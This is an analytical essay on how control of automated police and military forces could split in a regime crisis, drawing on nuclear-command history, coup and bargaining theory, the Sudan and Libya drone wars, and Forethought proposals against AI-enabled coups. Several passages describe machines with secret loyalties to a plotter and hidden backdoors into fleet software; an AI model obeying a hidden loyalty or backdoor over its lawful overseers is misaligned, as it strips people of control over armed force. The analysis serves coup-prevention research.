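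How a foreign supplier would behave in a regime crisis is largely conjecture. Anthropic could not shut down its models once the US Department of Defense had them, but a supplier that ran the software on its own servers or issued the credentials would have more power. Suppose a neighboring country makes Belmora's police robots and recognizes the speaker as acting president. It could give the speaker new credentials and let the president's expire. The president would still have the robots in his depots, but he couldn't use them until his engineers broke into their software. States have tried to avoid this kind of dependence. In October 1991, two months before the Soviet Union broke up, Yeltsin approved a policy paper that proposed ending missile design work outside Russia, starting with a design bureau and factories in Ukraine, according to Sokolski and Tertrais.

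### When command passes whole or lapses

Command of automated forces can stay undivided when a ruler falls or dies. His successor gains control of the whole force at once if the successor's own credentials already work or if the ruler hands his over. When Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev resigned in December 1991, he gave Yeltsin his nuclear command set, and hardly anyone in Russia questioned Yeltsin's control at the time.

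Sokolski and Tertrais list several other handovers that were less orderly. After Pakistan's military ruler, Zia ul-Haq, died suddenly in 1988, the new president kept the nuclear program's secret files instead of giving them to the prime minister, then gave them to the military when he left office in 1993. When Yeltsin had a heart attack in 1995, his chief bodyguard illegally took the nuclear briefcase and reportedly said, "Whoever has the button has the power." A bodyguard is often the person nearest to a ruler who collapses, even though he has no place in any line of succession.

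Command can also lapse, so that nobody can give an order the machines will accept. When President Ronald Reagan was shot in March 1981, his authentication codes ended up in an FBI evidence bag. Two months later, the new French president, François Mitterrand, left his country's launch codes at home in a suit. These lapses had little effect because neither country needed its codes at the time. A lapse in an automated police force would matter within hours, and its effects would depend on what designers had programmed the machines to do without orders. They might stop, return to their depots or continue with their last task. If a president ordered the machines to keep people out of a square and then died, they might continue until their batteries ran down because nobody could cancel the order.

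Designers can prevent a lapse in command by having it pass to someone else if the ruler stays silent for too long. The political scientist Peter Feaver describes a similar tradeoff with nuclear weapons, which should always fire when the proper authority orders it and never otherwise. Measures that help with one requirement tend to harm the other. Suppose Belmora's machines accept the defense minister's orders once the president has been silent for 12 hours. The president's death would then cause only a short gap, but the minister could also take over the force by keeping a living president away from a transmitter for 12 hours. A longer wait would make such a takeover harder, but it would also leave the country without a working force for longer if the president had died.

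### What happened to nuclear weapons in three crises

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for armed force that depends on codes. Sokolski and Tertrais count nine states that have built them, and four of those states have had political crises severe enough to affect the weapons' security or control. In three cases, different people held different components of command.

| Crisis | Legal authority | Possession | Technical command | Ending |
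|---|---|---|---|---|
| French test device in Algeria, April 1961 | President Charles de Gaulle | The test unit under General Jean Thiry, among troops of doubtful loyalty | The test team, using equipment at the site | Thiry detonated the device, hours after the revolt had collapsed |
| Soviet coup, August 1991 | Gorbachev | The armed services and the defense ministry unit that stored the weapons | Disputed | The coup failed, and Gorbachev regained control after about 73 hours |
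| Soviet weapons in Ukraine, from 1991 | Contested between Russia and Ukraine | Units based in Ukraine, some of which had sworn loyalty to it | Yeltsin and Shaposhnikov | The weapons went to Russia in stages, ending by 1996 |

#### The generals' revolt in Algeria

On the night of April 21, 1961, four French generals who opposed independence for Algeria began to seize its capital, Algiers. Far to the south, at Reggan, a team was preparing France's fourth nuclear test. Tertrais reconstructed what followed in his chapter of the book. The device was not ready, so the team had planned the test for about May 1, but de Gaulle ordered them to hold it sooner. One of the rebel leaders, Maurice Challe, telephoned Thiry, whom he knew well from the air force, and asked him to keep the bomb for the rebels.

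Thiry hesitated for about a day. The commander of French forces in the Sahara had joined the revolt and ordered the units at Reggan to obey Challe. The base newsletter printed statements from both Paris and Algiers. The officer in charge of the site was so unsure of the armored troops there that he kept them out in the desert on the pretext of an exercise. To move the device to the firing tower, the team sent an empty convoy under guard while an engineer drove the core there in his own Citroën. Thiry had the device detonated at 6:05 a.m. on April 25. The generals had given up about four hours earlier, but nobody at Reggan knew. The yield was about one kiloton instead of the expected 6 to 18, probably because of hurried preparation and bad weather.

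Historians have disagreed about how dangerous this was. Some accounts said that France exploded the device to stop the rebels from capturing it. The terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins once said this never happened, but RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013) says that the generals "conceivably might have ended up with a nuclear device". Tertrais takes a middle position, concluding that de Gaulle mainly wanted to show who was in charge, that Thiry was partly worried about capture, and that the rebels never seriously tried to take the device. The online magazine Jadaliyya (2022) follows him in warning against exaggerating the risk.

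Seizing the device would not have given the rebels a usable weapon. The test team kept the explosives and the core in separate places, and the equipment for assembling them was in the firing tower, about 50 kilometers from the stores. The rebels could have used the device for blackmail or propaganda, but they would have needed a new way to assemble and detonate it anywhere else. In Belmora, a colonel who seized a depot but had no credentials would be in a similar position. He might still wreck the robots to keep the president from using them, and a president who expected to lose the depot might do the same.

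#### The Soviet coup of August 1991

The World (2016) describes the Soviet president's nuclear briefcase as a portable device that connected him to the rocket forces' underground command center. It had no button. The defense minister and the chief of the general staff also had briefcases. At 4:32 p.m. on August 18, 1991, the KGB, the Soviet security service, cut off all communications at the house in Crimea where President Gorbachev was on vacation. The officers in charge of his briefcase answered only to him, but the KGB controlled who could enter and leave the grounds. The next day, on orders from the general staff, the officers took the briefcase back to Moscow with its memory erased.

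Scholars disagree about who could have launched Soviet weapons at that point. Nikolai Sokov, who wrote the book's Soviet chapter, argues that the command system registered the president as out of contact and gave full powers to the other two briefcases. Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov, a leader of the coup, had one of these briefcases. In Sokov's account, Yazov and the chief of staff could raise the alert level, and could order retaliation if the warning system detected an attack. It is unclear whether they could have ordered a launch if it had not detected one.

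Tsypkin (2004) reaches a different conclusion in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, using testimony prosecutors collected from the officers involved. He reports that operators in Moscow deactivated the two remaining briefcases, and that the heads of the rocket forces, navy and air force agreed to block orders from the plotters. The colonel responsible for the president's briefcase testified that the whole system stopped working without it. But Tsypkin also cites a senior Soviet official who said the general staff could retaliate without the president's authorization.

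Some forces did respond to orders from the top on August 19. A navigator told Sokov that ground staff at an air base near Khabarovsk loaded nuclear weapons onto aircraft for the first time he could remember. This is evidence that the plotters could put forces on alert, but not that they could have launched a missile. It is also uncertain how many of the briefcase-holders belonged to the plot. Tsypkin counts the chief of staff, Mikhail Moiseev, among its supporters, but the Los Angeles Times (1991) corrected a report that had said so, because nobody had established that Moiseev supported the plot. Gorbachev denied that he had.

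Gorbachev regained control on August 21, after the coup failed. According to the National Security Archive (2021), US Senator Sam Nunn asked him about nuclear command on September 2 and was not reassured. Tsypkin considers the technical barriers to a seizure strong but the political ones weak. Sokov points out that it took only three people, the heads of the KGB, the defense ministry and the general staff, to remove nuclear command from the president. The authorities soon removed the president's bodyguards from KGB control, and Yeltsin later put government communications under a separate agency, so that no one person controlled both.

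#### Soviet weapons in Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, four of the new states had nuclear weapons on their territory. The codes passed to Yeltsin in Moscow, but missiles and bombers remained in Ukraine, and some of the officers in charge of them swore allegiance to Ukraine. Sokov writes that this enabled Ukraine to use some of the delivery systems, but reportedly not to arm the weapons. Ukraine also looked for a way to block launches from its soil, which a state may be able to do even if it can't fire the weapons itself.

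Experts in the Soviet rocket forces estimated that Ukraine could take operational control of the strategic missiles on its territory in nine months. But a Ukrainian military study in the fall of 1991 found little reason to try. The missiles' ranges were so long that they couldn't hit Moscow or anything else west of the Urals, and Ukraine would have needed new targeting data and an expensive industry to maintain the weapons. Ukrainian leaders still considered taking control until about May 1992, when the last short-range weapons left for Russia. The remaining withdrawals from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan continued until 1996.

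Most regime crises last less than nine months, so codes can protect a ruler through the weeks when his survival is in doubt. They protect him less if the country stays divided. If a rebel brigade in Belmora held a port and 2,000 locked robots for a year, its engineers might find a way to command the robots.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

States have few nuclear weapons, and nobody can use them to clear a square or guard a ministry. Control of them therefore had little effect on who governed. The generals in Algiers gave up because too few soldiers and civilians supported them, and the Soviet plotters failed even though they had taken the president's briefcase. In both crises, human forces held the streets and buildings. If machines did this instead, control of their keys would have a much greater effect on who governed.

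Nuclear weapons are meant to stay unused, so designers can make every use depend on a few people at the top, but police robots would have to act thousands of times a day. A president can't approve each arrest, so he would have to give limited credentials to many district commanders and shift supervisors. Each set of credentials would create another way for command to split, although a supervisor with access to only 20 robots for one night could do little. A robot is also much easier to turn on its owner than a missile whose range is unsuited to hitting him.

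Codes may also protect cheaper machines less well than they have protected nuclear weapons. Governments had strong reasons to secure those weapons but sometimes did it badly. In the early 1980s, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe had old four-digit combination locks, Sokolski and Tertrais report, and crews armed one type of British bomb with a bicycle-lock key until 1998. A ministry that buys 30,000 patrol robots from the lowest bidder may not secure them any better.

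Finally, much of what happened in these cases depended on individual people's decisions. Thiry sided with Paris over Algiers, and Soviet commanders reportedly agreed to ignore the plotters. An automated force would have fewer people in such positions. The reassuring outcomes may have depended on human discretion that automation removes.

### How this differs from a split among soldiers

When a human army splits, thousands of people make decisions, as officers choose a side and their soldiers choose whether to follow them. How an automated force divides depends on a few key-holders, the administrators who manage their credentials, and whoever guards the depots. Belmora's eight brigades might contain 200 officers whose choices matter, while control of its machines might depend on 20 people, most of whom work in the same two ministries.

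A split among human forces usually takes days to develop and gives some warning. Trucks fail to start, units arrive late and officers stop answering the telephone, so everyone watching can revise their guesses about who will win. An automated fleet could patrol normally for the president at noon and take orders from the chief of staff a minute later. The machines would still need time to move and recharge, so the new balance of force might not be visible in the streets until evening. But there would have been no period of wavering in which the president could offer concessions or replace a commander, or in which his opponents could see that he was weakening.

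Protesters sometimes win over soldiers one by one, but neither side can do this with machines, so each tries to persuade the key-holders instead. Challe tried this when he telephoned Thiry, an officer he knew. The call failed, but had it succeeded, the whole device would have changed hands at once. Likewise, a general who wins over one of Belmora's key-holders gains a fleet, whereas in the past he would have won over one hesitant colonel and still had to persuade the colonel's men.

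Ordinary people would have less influence on such a division, but they could still obstruct it. In January 1990, as nationalists in Soviet Azerbaijan were reportedly trying to seize nuclear weapons, a crowd of mostly women, children and old men blocked a runway near Baku to stop bombers from flying the weapons out. One participant told Sokov anonymously that a bomber crew fired its cannon into the concrete, moving the line of fire toward the crowd until people scattered. The planes then took off, but the unrest alarmed Moscow enough that it later withdrew nuclear weapons from almost all the Soviet republics. People who surrounded a robot depot in Belmora might delay the machines inside, although machines already on the streets could return to clear them.

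A crowd can also affect what key-holders expect. Tsypkin argues that senior Soviet officers held back in August 1991 partly because they feared punishment from Gorbachev or Yeltsin if the coup collapsed, and Yeltsin's open resistance made that more likely. Belmora's chief of staff has the same reason to watch the crowd. If 300,000 people stay in the square, he may decide that the president is finished and defect with the army's machines. The protesters would then have influenced 35 percent of the country's force by changing one man's mind, but they could not have known in advance whose mind they needed to change. He would also owe his new position as much to his keys as to the protesters.

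## What could follow when rival factions each command machines

Suppose Belmora's president and chief of staff fall out over the election. As before, the president's machines make up 40 percent of the country's force, the chief of staff's make up 35 percent, and the rest is human. One side might win within days, or the two might agree to divide power. They might also fight for years, or reach a stalemate that lasts because foreign governments keep supplying both. No two automated forces have ever fought for control of a country, so the nearest evidence comes from past coups, the theory of why wars start, and recent wars in Sudan and Libya in which both sides had drones.

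### Why a few battalions have been enough

In many past coups a small group of soldiers beat a much larger army because most of that army did nothing. In *Seizing Power*, Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. He treats a coup as a *coordination game*, much as Gallopin treats soldiers' loyalty: each officer tries to back the side he expects most others to back. In a review of Singh's book, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, Orbach (2017) reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice.

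Plotters therefore try to make their victory look certain. They seize a broadcasting station and announce that they have already won, and if nobody contradicts them, the announcement can become true. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on the subject, describes another tactic. The plotters call the top commanders to a meeting and tell them that everyone present supports the coup. If nobody objects, each commander concludes that the others have agreed. A tenth of an army can beat the rest this way, even if most soldiers prefer the old government, because they don't know how many of their colleagues feel the same.

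Officers are also reluctant to fire on one another. Both sides hope to govern the country afterwards, so neither wants to ruin it. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers assassinated political and military leaders and occupied much of the city center. Orbach writes that they then became almost paralyzed whenever they met senior officers. They did not fight to the end, even though they probably faced a firing squad.

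Orbach accepts the general theory but thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians. The Tokyo rebels lost their remaining support when the emperor, whom they regarded as divine, ordered the army to put them down. In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized a television station, much as Singh would have recommended, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan still reached the public through an aide's phone, and angry crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks. Orbach also objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana.

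### When the other units are machines

A robot has no stake in who wins, so a broadcast can't persuade it to stand aside. Its behavior in a coup depends on its instructions for when its usual commander is silent or someone attacks its post. Davidson imagines a force in which 10 percent of the machines secretly obey a plotter and the other 90 percent do nothing in a constitutional crisis. The plotter would win without having to bluff anyone.

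If Belmora's designers had instead told every machine to defend its post against anyone without valid credentials, the same plotter would have to fight the other 90 percent. A single instruction could therefore make the old kind of coup much easier or nearly impossible.

Bluffing could still work on the people who control the machines. The chief of staff might convince the dozen officials who manage the police's credentials that the president has fled, even though he can't convince the 16,000 robots. Like Singh's officers, none of these officials would want to be the only one who had backed the loser. A forged message from a colleague might be enough to persuade them, as a radio broadcast was in Ghana.

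If the army's robots fight the guard's robots, no soldier has to fire on a comrade, which makes it easier to start shooting. It might also be easier to stop, because neither leader would have dead soldiers to avenge. But civilians could still be killed, because the robots would be fighting in a city full of people.

Automatic return fire would remove the delay that occurs when human commanders wait to see how things are going. The generals in Tokyo took three days to defeat the rebels because they wanted to avoid a battle in the city center. Two fleets with standing orders to return fire could be fighting across Belmora's capital minutes after a stray shot, before either key-holder had decided to go to war.

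### The deal that both sides should prefer

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why rational leaders ever fight. War destroys things of value, so both sides should do better by agreeing beforehand on a division that reflects their chances of winning. In Fearon's example, two states are dividing $100. Each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war, and fighting costs each of them $20. War is therefore worth $30 to each on average, and any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting.

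Fearon was writing about states, which have no higher authority to enforce their agreements. Belmora's president and chief of staff are in a similar position once neither fleet obeys the courts. If control of the government is worth 100 to each man and the other numbers are the same, they should be able to agree on any division that gives each of them more than 30.

Automation could reduce the number of such deals by making war less harmful to the leaders. If no soldiers die and no families protest, each man's losses from fighting might fall from 20 to 5. War would then be worth 45 to each, and only divisions between 45 and 55 would satisfy both. Only the leaders' own losses enter this calculation. If the war destroys Belmora's power stations and neither man depends on the people who lose their electricity, the country could suffer terribly while both leaders lose little. Automation could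 also increase their losses. A drone that can find a key-holder in his bunker makes war more dangerous for him than it has been for most leaders who sent other people to fight.

The presidency is hard to divide, since only one man can hold it. Fearon doubts that this explains many wars, because rivals can pay each other, trade one issue for another, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that war is a lottery that destroys part of the prize, so both sides would prefer a lottery with the same odds that destroys nothing. But if Belmora's rivals tossed a coin for the presidency, the loser would still have his fleet, and nothing would make him accept the result.

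### Uncertainty about strength

Bargaining can fail because the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose the president and the chief of staff are fighting over something worth 100 to each of them. The president thinks his chance of winning is 75 percent, and the chief of staff thinks his own is 70 percent. If each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins, the president expects war to leave him with 55 and the chief of staff expects 50. These add up to 105, so no division of the 100 can give both what they expect from fighting.

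Rival leaders could compare what they know, but each has reasons to exaggerate his strengths and hide his plans. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905, Japan's leaders knew much more than Russia's about how well the Japanese army could fight. Fearon argues that they couldn't use this knowledge to get a better deal, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe them and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made its victory less likely.

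Automated forces could make such secrets more important. Suppose the chief of staff's engineers have found a flaw that lets them freeze the police robots. If he demonstrates it, the president's engineers will fix it, but if he says nothing, the president will overestimate his own strength and demand too much. But automation also removes one of the largest unknowns in a human army, whether the soldiers will obey. Two leaders who knew the number and type of each other's machines might predict the result of a war better than generals who have to guess about morale.

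Powell thinks uncertainty is a poor explanation for long wars. He cites Fearon's observation that after a few years, fighters on both sides of an insurgency usually understand each other's capabilities, tactics and resolve. This may be less true when factions use machines, because a software update could change how a whole fleet fights.

### The advantage of striking first

Fearon compares some rivals to two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone.

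Suppose Belmora's two rivals have 100 to divide, and whichever strikes first has a 75 percent chance of winning it all. If each would lose 20 by fighting, striking first is worth an average of 55 to either man. Each would then need at least 55 to keep the peace, which adds up to more than the 100 available. If striking first gave a 65 percent chance, each would need only 45, and peace would be possible. The problem gets much worse when the rivals lose less by fighting. If each would lose only 5, no division would keep the peace once the first striker's chance of winning was above 55 percent.

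Fearon doubts that leaders often reason this way. Even the leaders of 1914, many of whom believed that attacking had advantages, had previously lived at peace with the same weapons. He expects these advantages mainly to leave fewer workable deals and make other disputes harder to settle.

How much a first strike would help against an automated force depends on the force's design. If all the president's robots charge at three depots and use one network, a surprise attack by a rival might disable most of them within an hour. Robots spread across the country and able to operate without a network would be harder to disable, so both sides would have less reason to attack first. But if the two sides reached a deal after fighting began, an order to stop might take longer to reach every machine.

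Some weapons make total victory or total defeat more likely without favoring the attacker. Fearon points out that such weapons may discourage war among leaders who care most about their own survival. A key-holder who knew that losing one battle would mean losing his whole fleet might prefer a poor deal to fighting.

### Promises that neither side can trust

Even rivals who agree about their chances of winning may fight if those chances are about to change. Suppose the president has a 50 percent chance today, but robots he has ordered from abroad will raise it to 80 percent by spring. He can offer the chief of staff half the ministries now, but nothing will stop him from taking them back then. The chief of staff may therefore prefer to fight now, while his chances are still even.

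Powell finds this mechanism behind several kinds of war. In his model of a rising rival, the declining side attacks if

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*,

provided that both sides care enough about the future. Here Δ is the increase in the rival's chance of winning, and *d* is the fraction of the prize that war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of what Belmora's rivals are fighting over, an increase of 30 percentage points gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which is more than 0.2, so the chief of staff attacks. With an increase of 20 points the left side is only 0.16, and he can accept a deal. Powell treats a first-strike advantage as another such shift, because a leader who chooses to talk gives his rival the opportunity to attack first.

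Machines could make power shift faster. Training a new brigade takes months and is hard to hide, but a supplier could deliver thousands of finished robots, and one update could improve all of them overnight. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* similarly argues that there is a significant risk of war between states before one of them develops far superior AI. Within a country, the balance might be steadier if both factions bought similar machines at a similar pace.

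Disarmament also causes a sudden shift in power. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, Walter (1997) found that 55 percent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended in negotiated settlements, compared with 20 percent of civil wars. The two sides held formal peace negotiations in 17 of Walter's 41 civil war cases, and nearly all of these talks produced at least a draft ceasefire. Walter argues that most still failed because both sides had to give up their separate armies, and whoever disarmed first would be unable to enforce the deal or survive an attack. *Civil War Termination* (2013) adds that a government may withdraw its concessions once the rebels have disbanded, so rebels often have to fight until they win or lose outright.

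In Walter's cases, negotiations always succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the settlement and usually failed when none did. The outside power needed its own interest in keeping the peace, enough military force to punish a violation, and a way to show that it would act, such as stationing troops in the country.

Disarming an automated force would in some ways be easier than disarming soldiers. Inspectors can count robots in a warehouse, and the robots won't take their rifles home and join a militia. But proving that someone had given up control of them would be harder. The chief of staff could hand over all his credentials and keep a hidden way into the software. If the president suspected this, he might hide some of his own machines, and both men would then have a reason to delay disarming.

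### Conditions that favor each outcome

| Outcome | Conditions that favor it |
|---|---|
| Quick victory | A first strike disables most of the rival's fleet, or the rival's machines stop when he is captured |
| Negotiated division of power | Both expect a costly draw, neither gains much by striking first, and each can keep his own machines |
| Long civil war | Both can replace their losses, and each holds territory with its own income and electricity |
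| Stalemate held up from abroad | Neither can replace his losses alone, and each has a foreign backer unwilling to let him lose |

Past civil wars offer some support for expecting a quick result. In *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?*, Fearon (2004) examined 128 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. The 22 that grew out of coups or popular revolutions lasted a median of 2.1 years, compared with an estimated 9 years for the others. Among completed wars, their median death toll was 4,000, compared with 29,000 for the others.

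Fearon's explanation is that plotters in a capital hope to set off a rush of support for their side, which soon either happens or doesn't. A war between factions that each command machines might not work this way. If each fleet obeys only whoever holds its keys, early success doesn't bring over the other side's machines, and the war becomes a contest to destroy the other side's machines and replace one's own.

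The same difference could make negotiation easier. Fearon argues that coup plotters can't bargain beforehand because revealing the plot would leave them almost no chance of success. Belmora's chief of staff has no plot to reveal, and he would still have 35 percent of the force after making his demands. He could bargain openly unless the president was able to cancel his credentials. A settlement might then let each man keep his machines and control separate ministries or regions. It would last only while neither expected the balance of force to change much.

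Automation could also shorten some civil wars by making governments less afraid to build strong armies. *Persistence of Civil Wars* proposes that civilian governments in weakly institutionalized countries keep their armies too small to defeat rebels, because a stronger army might seize power. A president who trusted his machines could build a larger force and defeat the rebels sooner. That force would help him much less against a chief of staff who already commanded a comparable fleet of machines.

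### Sudan since April 2023

War broke out in Sudan on April 15, 2023, between the army, under General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group under Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo. The former dictator, Omar al-Bashir, had built up the RSF partly as protection against his own army. After he fell in 2019, the two commanders shared power with civilians, then took full power in a 2021 coup. They later fell out over how quickly to merge the RSF into the army. The army wanted it done in about two years and the RSF in about ten. This dispute helped start the war, and it involved the same disarmament problem that Walter found at the end of civil wars.

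Both sides in Sudan's war get weapons from abroad. Iran and Turkey have reportedly supplied drones to the army, and the United Arab Emirates denies repeated accusations that it arms the RSF. allAfrica's *Drones The Major Cause of Sudan's Civilian Deaths in 2026, Says UN* (2026) covers a November briefing by Li Fung, who leads the UN Human Rights Office's team for Sudan. She said that a war economy, a steady supply of weapons and other outside support had enabled both sides to keep fighting, but she did not name suppliers.

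From January to October 2026, the UN documented the killing of more than 2,230 civilians, close to three-quarters of them in drone strikes. It said the RSF carried out 29 drone strikes on electricity facilities and fuel stations in 11 states in just over two weeks from October 20. The strikes caused widespread blackouts and affected millions of people far from the front. The war as a whole has killed at least 59,000 people and displaced around 14 million, according to aid organizations cited in The National's *Al Burhan's forces push towards RSF stronghold* (2026).

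Yet the war still depends on large numbers of people. The conflict monitor Acled, cited by the Emirati newspaper The National, reported that the army and its allies had retaken more than 30 towns and villages in the Kordofan region since the start of November, using extensive ground operations as well as air strikes. An Acled analyst also said that a wave of defections among RSF commanders was weakening the group. Long-range drones had not prevented these defections. allAfrica's *SAF Continues Targeting Gatherings and Movements of Al-Dagalo Militia* (2026) reports the army's unverified claim that it destroyed 150 combat vehicles in the last week of November.

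Mereja Media's *West Kordofan drone strike kills 11 on Ghubeish market truck* reports that the army announced full control of North Kordofan on November 26. A map from November 17 still showed the RSF holding most of West Kordofan. The RSF was also making small gains in the southeast, according to Hendawi's *Sudan war grinds on with RSF seeking to stretch SAF's resources thin* (2026). Ceasefire efforts had failed earlier in the year, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Timeline April-June 2026* (2026). The war fits Fearon's definition of a coup-related civil war because both leaders had recently held power in the government they were fighting over. It has lasted more than three and a half years, longer than most wars of that kind.

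### Libya in 2019 and 2020

Foreign support changed the course of Libya's war. In April 2019, General Khalifa Haftar, whose forces controlled the east, attacked the internationally recognized government in Tripoli. The United Arab Emirates supported him with Chinese-made Wing Loong drones, and Turkey supplied the government with Bayraktar TB2 drones. In November 2019, with Haftar's troops still stuck on the edge of the capital, the UN envoy Ghassan Salamé estimated that drones had carried out more than 800 strikes in support of Haftar and about 240 in support of the government.

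Turkey then sent military advisers, air defenses and Syrian fighters, while Russian mercenaries fought for Haftar. His forces withdrew from around Tripoli in June 2020, and the two sides signed a ceasefire that October. Each side kept its own armed forces, and the country remained politically divided. A UN panel of experts later reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which could attack without a data link to an operator, were among the weapons used against Haftar's retreating troops. It remains unclear whether any chose a target without human help.

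Libya's war shows how a supplier can change the balance of power within months. Such a rapid shift is associated with war in Powell's model, but in Libya it ended the fighting around the capital, because Haftar retreated instead of accepting total defeat. Neither Turkey nor the Emirates could have won with drones alone. Thousands of Libyan and foreign fighters held the front lines, and neither side could control a town without sending people into it.

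### How a war between machines might end

In a war fought by people, soldiers desert, volunteers become scarce and families turn against the fighting. A leader who loses robots faces less of this pressure, but he still needs money, parts and electricity to replace them.

Suppose Belmora's chief of staff starts with 14,000 robots, loses 1,000 a month and receives 600 from a foreign supplier. His fleet lasts 35 months. If the supplier stops, it lasts 14 months, and if deliveries rise to 1,000 a month, the fleet never runs out. The war might end because a foreign government with no one fighting there no longer wanted to pay for it. A supplier who wanted to end the war could have more influence than any general in Belmora.

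Each side would also look for targets that the other could not replace. It might bomb factories, charging stations or the grid that powers them, all of which civilians need too. The recent strikes on Sudan's power supply suggest how much of the country such a campaign could reach. Fearon found that civil wars lasted longer where rebels earned money from contraband such as drugs or diamonds, since they could keep fighting without much public support. A faction with machines and income from a gold mine might need even less support.

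The conflict might end most quickly if a key-holder died or was captured and had no successor with working credentials. Giving a successor credentials would leave his rival with less reason to kill him, but he might fear that the successor would then need him less.

### Whether such a division could lead to democracy

Divisions among rulers have sometimes helped bring democracy. The political scientists Nam Kyu Kim and Alex Kroeger distinguish two ways nonviolent protest can lead to democracy. Protesters can bring down the regime or pressure incumbents into reforming it. Divisions among the elite can make reform more likely, because a faction that fears its rivals may offer elections in return for popular support.

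Sudan is a warning about such offers. In February 2023, two months before the war, Dagalo publicly called the 2021 coup a mistake and presented himself as a supporter of civilian rule. He had an obvious reason to seek civilian allies against the army. No election followed, and his forces later committed widespread abuses against civilians.

A faction with 20,000 robots and foreign money would have even less reason to keep such a promise. Belmora's president might still want people to cheer for him, but he would lose little by breaking his word to them.

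Partial automation could leave the public with more influence. In Belmora, the human quarter of the force could give either man the larger total, so both would have a strong reason to court soldiers and the families and neighbors whose opinions soldiers care about. If machines made up almost the entire force, soldiers could decide which side was larger only when the two fleets were nearly equal. A foreign supplier might also demand elections in return for its help, though the suppliers in Sudan and Libya have not generally done so.

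Even rivals who needed nothing from the public might accept an election to avoid the losses of war. It would work like the coin toss, except that voters would determine the odds. In the earlier example, war is worth 30 to each man when he loses 20 by fighting, so he would prefer a winner-take-all election if his chance of winning it were above 30 percent. If he lost only 5 by fighting, he would need a chance above 45 percent. Smaller losses from war therefore make an election less acceptable to a leader who expects to lose it, and his consent often matters most.

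Guarantees for the loser would help. If the loser kept his freedom, some income and a seat in parliament, worth 15 in total, the winner would get 85. With fighting costs of 20, a president would then accept an election if his chance of winning it was above about 21 percent, provided he believed the winner would keep the bargain.

He and the chief of staff might each insist on keeping their machines as insurance. The new government would then hold office while two men outside its control commanded three-quarters of the country's force. Voters could replace the government, but any government that tried to take either fleet could restart the conflict the election was meant to settle.

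## Dividing control on purpose, and the risk of civil war

Belmora's president and chief of staff could fight a civil war because each man has his own machines. Yet some proposals for preventing coups would deliberately divide control among more people. Governments have long divided their human forces to prevent coups, and their experience suggests which kinds of division are dangerous.

### Proposals to keep one person from commanding the machines

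Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. They worry that a head of state or general could send a whole force into the capital without persuading anyone. They suggest two ways to prevent this.

One way to divide control is to keep the ordinary chain of command. Junior officers would each control a small group of machines, and a general could use many groups only by going through those officers. If 300 lieutenants in Belmora each commanded 100 robots, the president would need most of the lieutenants to cooperate to clear the square. The lieutenants could defect together or split, much as human units do, so both democracy and civil war would remain possible.

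The other is a form of joint control, in which a large group of machines would act as a unit, but only after several senior officials had approved the order. Bigger changes of objective might need more approvals. A court might be able to veto unlawful orders, though it couldn't use the veto to direct the machines. Forethought's report warns against going further and training AI systems to defer completely to a committee that interprets the law, because the committee could then stage a coup itself.

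The report recommends buying machines from several independent providers to guard against secret loyalties. It also calls for several AI developers, because the protection fails if every provider relies on the same one. In case machines join a coup, it proposes a remote off-switch that works without the AI's cooperation, though whoever holds the switch can also disarm the country.

More tentatively, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. Only human soldiers would deal with a domestic insurrection, so a president would again depend on people who might refuse. The rule would do less to prevent a war between factions, because it would still let machines attack other AI systems inside the country.

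These recommendations are meant for democracies, though the report says many of the principles apply more widely. A dictator might adopt some of them to protect himself. He could use the machines to counterbalance his subordinates, dividing them among men who distrust one another and keeping a key to every machine himself.

### What rival forces have done to coups

To study counterbalancing for her book *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, De Bruin compiled data on the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years, using more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources (*6+1 Questions*, 2021). Coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who had counterweights to the army, such as presidential guards or militarized police. But counterweights could also provoke new coup attempts, and they made an attempt more likely to escalate into civil war.

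The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* gives two reasons why counterweights help defeat coups. Plotters may find it hard to coordinate with a separate force in secret, and members of that force may resist because they expect the new rulers to demote or disband them. De Bruin examined 16 coup attempts, 12 of which failed, and found much more evidence for the second reason. In an automated force, only the key-holders would have this motive to resist, so resistance to a coup could depend on a handful of people.

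De Bruin also found that the risk of a coup attempt was higher in the year after a ruler created a new counterweight. She acknowledges that this may be because rulers who already expect a coup have more reason to create a counterweight. New militias and intelligence services were associated with more coup attempts, while new presidential guards and militarized police showed no statistically significant relationship. Her case studies only partly match these results. Rulers in Sierra Leone and Cuba successfully built up paramilitary police, but soldiers overthrew Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana, who had created a presidential guard.

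De Bruin told Hamilton College that leaders keep using counterbalancing partly because it succeeds against coups already under way. A reviewer for PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, was less impressed with its ability to prevent coups and wanted to see whether the results for coup success change with different measures of counterbalancing.

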